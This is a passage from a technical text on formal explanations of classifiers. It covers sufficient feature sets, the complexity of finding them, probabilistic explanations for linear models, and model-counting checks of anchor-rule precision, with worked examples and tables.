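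The methods in earlier sections nearly always differ in this way. Carter and colleagues insert an average vector, MiCE inserts words written by a language model, and an anchor rule allows exceptions that a contrastive search may find. An investigator therefore can't derive one explanation from another, or treat a lack of overlap as evidence that one is wrong. It is more useful to put the words from the contrastive edit next to the supposedly sufficient words and query the model again. In the altered classifier, a single query with "great, supposedly" would show that {great} doesn't guarantee the prediction.

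### The cost of certainty

With $p$ features that are each either on or off, fixing the set $S$ leaves $2^{p-|S|}$ combinations of the others. An investigator who can only query the model may have to test all of them, because the model could return a different label for any untested combination. For 20 features and a set of three, that is 131,072 queries. For a 100-word review and a set of five words, it is about $4 \times 10^{28}$. A single query that returns a different label refutes the claim that $S$ is sufficient.

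Estimating a rate takes far fewer queries, because the 738 random ones calculated earlier are enough for any number of features. But if only one of the $4 \times 10^{28}$ combinations gets a different label, random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

Certainty is practical when there are few possible inputs, as with the 124,416 requests behind GlassGate's exact checker. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) notes that, given a table of the model's label for every input, algorithms can find all the minimal sets of both kinds in time polynomial in the table's size. This means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, but the table doubles in size with each added on/off feature.

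Someone who can read the model's internals can sometimes avoid this growth. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard four questions are to answer for three kinds of classifier with on/off features.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a flip within $k$ changes? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
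| Is this set sufficient with certainty? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions are positive? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here generalise decision trees. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a flip, the proposed solution is the edited input. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always confirms quickly that none exists. #P is the corresponding class for counting solutions.

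*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains that finding a neural network's smallest sufficient set is hard because there are exponentially many sets to consider, and even checking one of them is coNP-complete. Researchers widely believe that the resulting complexity class, $\Sigma_2^p$, is harder than NP.

A weaker definition of sufficiency doesn't make the smallest set easy to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that the problem is still NP-complete for neural networks when checking sufficiency takes only one masked query. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. The whole input is always sufficient and at most $n$ times as large as the smallest non-empty set, where $n$ is the number of features. But guaranteeing a set within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ of the smallest is NP-hard, whether sufficiency means preserving the prediction under masking or with high probability.

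These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a quick answer for a particular network and input. They explain why practical searches such as backward selection guarantee only a 1-minimal set.

### Sets that hold with high probability

Accepting rare exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a classifier with 1,000 on/off features, all of them on. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the label is positive when the total is at least 1,250. To guarantee this label, we must fix 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if we fix only the first and set each of the others by a coin flip, about 500 of them will be on, twice as many as necessary. The label is then positive with a probability above 0.999999.

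A drawback of allowing exceptions is that fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose we give the altered toy classifier the text "supposedly great, not bad" and let $D$ keep or mask each word with equal probability. The rule {not} has a precision of 0.625, because a copy is positive if it keeps "bad", or if it keeps "great" and loses "supposedly". If we add "supposedly" to the rule, a copy is positive only if it keeps "bad", so the precision falls to 0.5.

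A search that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that is 1-minimal but not minimal. For decision trees, finding a minimal set that guarantees the prediction takes polynomial time, but finding one that preserves it with high probability is NP-hard, even though this requirement is weaker.

Subercaseaux and colleagues found an exception in linear classifiers, provided that each feature outside the set is equally likely to be on or off. Their algorithm scores each feature by how much its current value favours the label. When the label is positive, the score is the feature's weight if the feature is on and minus the weight if it is off. When the label is negative, the signs reverse. The best set of $k$ features is always the $k$ features with the highest scores, so the algorithm only has to find the right $k$, using binary search and random sampling.

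In one example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5, and the first, fourth and fifth features are on. The total is 6, so the label is positive, and the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing no features gives a positive label with probability 1/4. Fixing the first raises this probability to 1/2, adding the third raises it to 7/8, and adding the fourth raises it to 1. An investigator who requires a probability of at least 80% needs to fix the first and third features.

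The algorithm picks a random target probability between $\delta - \varepsilon$ and $\delta + \varepsilon$, because checking whether a set meets the target takes too many samples when the set's true probability is almost equal to it. The result is therefore not guaranteed to be the smallest set for exactly the required probability $\delta$. The running time is polynomial, but Subercaseaux and colleagues say that 500 features, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure already require a lot of computation. Under their formula, each step of the binary search needs more than a hundred million samples. The algorithm also needs the classifier's weights, so black-box access isn't enough.

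Explaining a model's labels in general, instead of one prediction, is also tractable in some cases. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, take the probability that a set of features preserves the label and average it over all inputs. An extra feature can lower this probability for one input, as adding "supposedly" did, but they prove that it never lowers the average. Removing features one at a time therefore leads to a minimal set. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes its labels in polynomial time. The same task is NP-hard for a single prediction when the model is a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

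An investigator with black-box access could use this method, because it needs only the model's label for each row of the dataset. But a column with a different value in every row, such as an account number, would pass the method's test on its own, since each row would match only itself. The investigator should remove such columns or group their values into ranges first.

### The precision of anchor rules, measured by counting

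Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), compared the anchor software's precision estimates with the share of inputs that get the original label among all possible inputs satisfying the rule. They used binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a program can translate such a network into a formula of true-or-false variables. They added the rule to the formula and estimated how many inputs satisfy the rule and how many of those get the original label. The second number divided by the first is the rule's precision when every combination of input values counts equally.

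They tested 300 rules on each of three datasets, with a required precision of 0.95. The anchor software reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The table shows how far, on average, the counted precision was from the reported precision.

| Data | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

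On the income data, the counted precision was only about 0.65 on average. An input is "near" the original if it differs in at most half of the features that the rule leaves free.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the software's estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets. But the estimates and the count describe different distributions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the software misjudged its own samples. The anchor method copies the free columns from real rows, whereas the count weights every combination equally, including people who could hardly exist, such as a husband recorded as female and never married. The same rule can therefore hold for 99% of realistic rows but only 65% of all combinations.

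The counts are also approximate. With the settings used, the counting program guarantees only that each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, which on its own is too loose to establish these gaps. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%, and they report similar accuracy in their own preliminary experiments.

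An investigator with black-box access can make the first comparison without a formula by fixing the rule's columns, drawing a value for each remaining column uniformly at random from its possible values, and querying the model on 738 such rows. If precision is far lower on these rows than on realistic ones, the rule depends on relations between columns in the data, and a reader shouldn't apply it to unusual cases.
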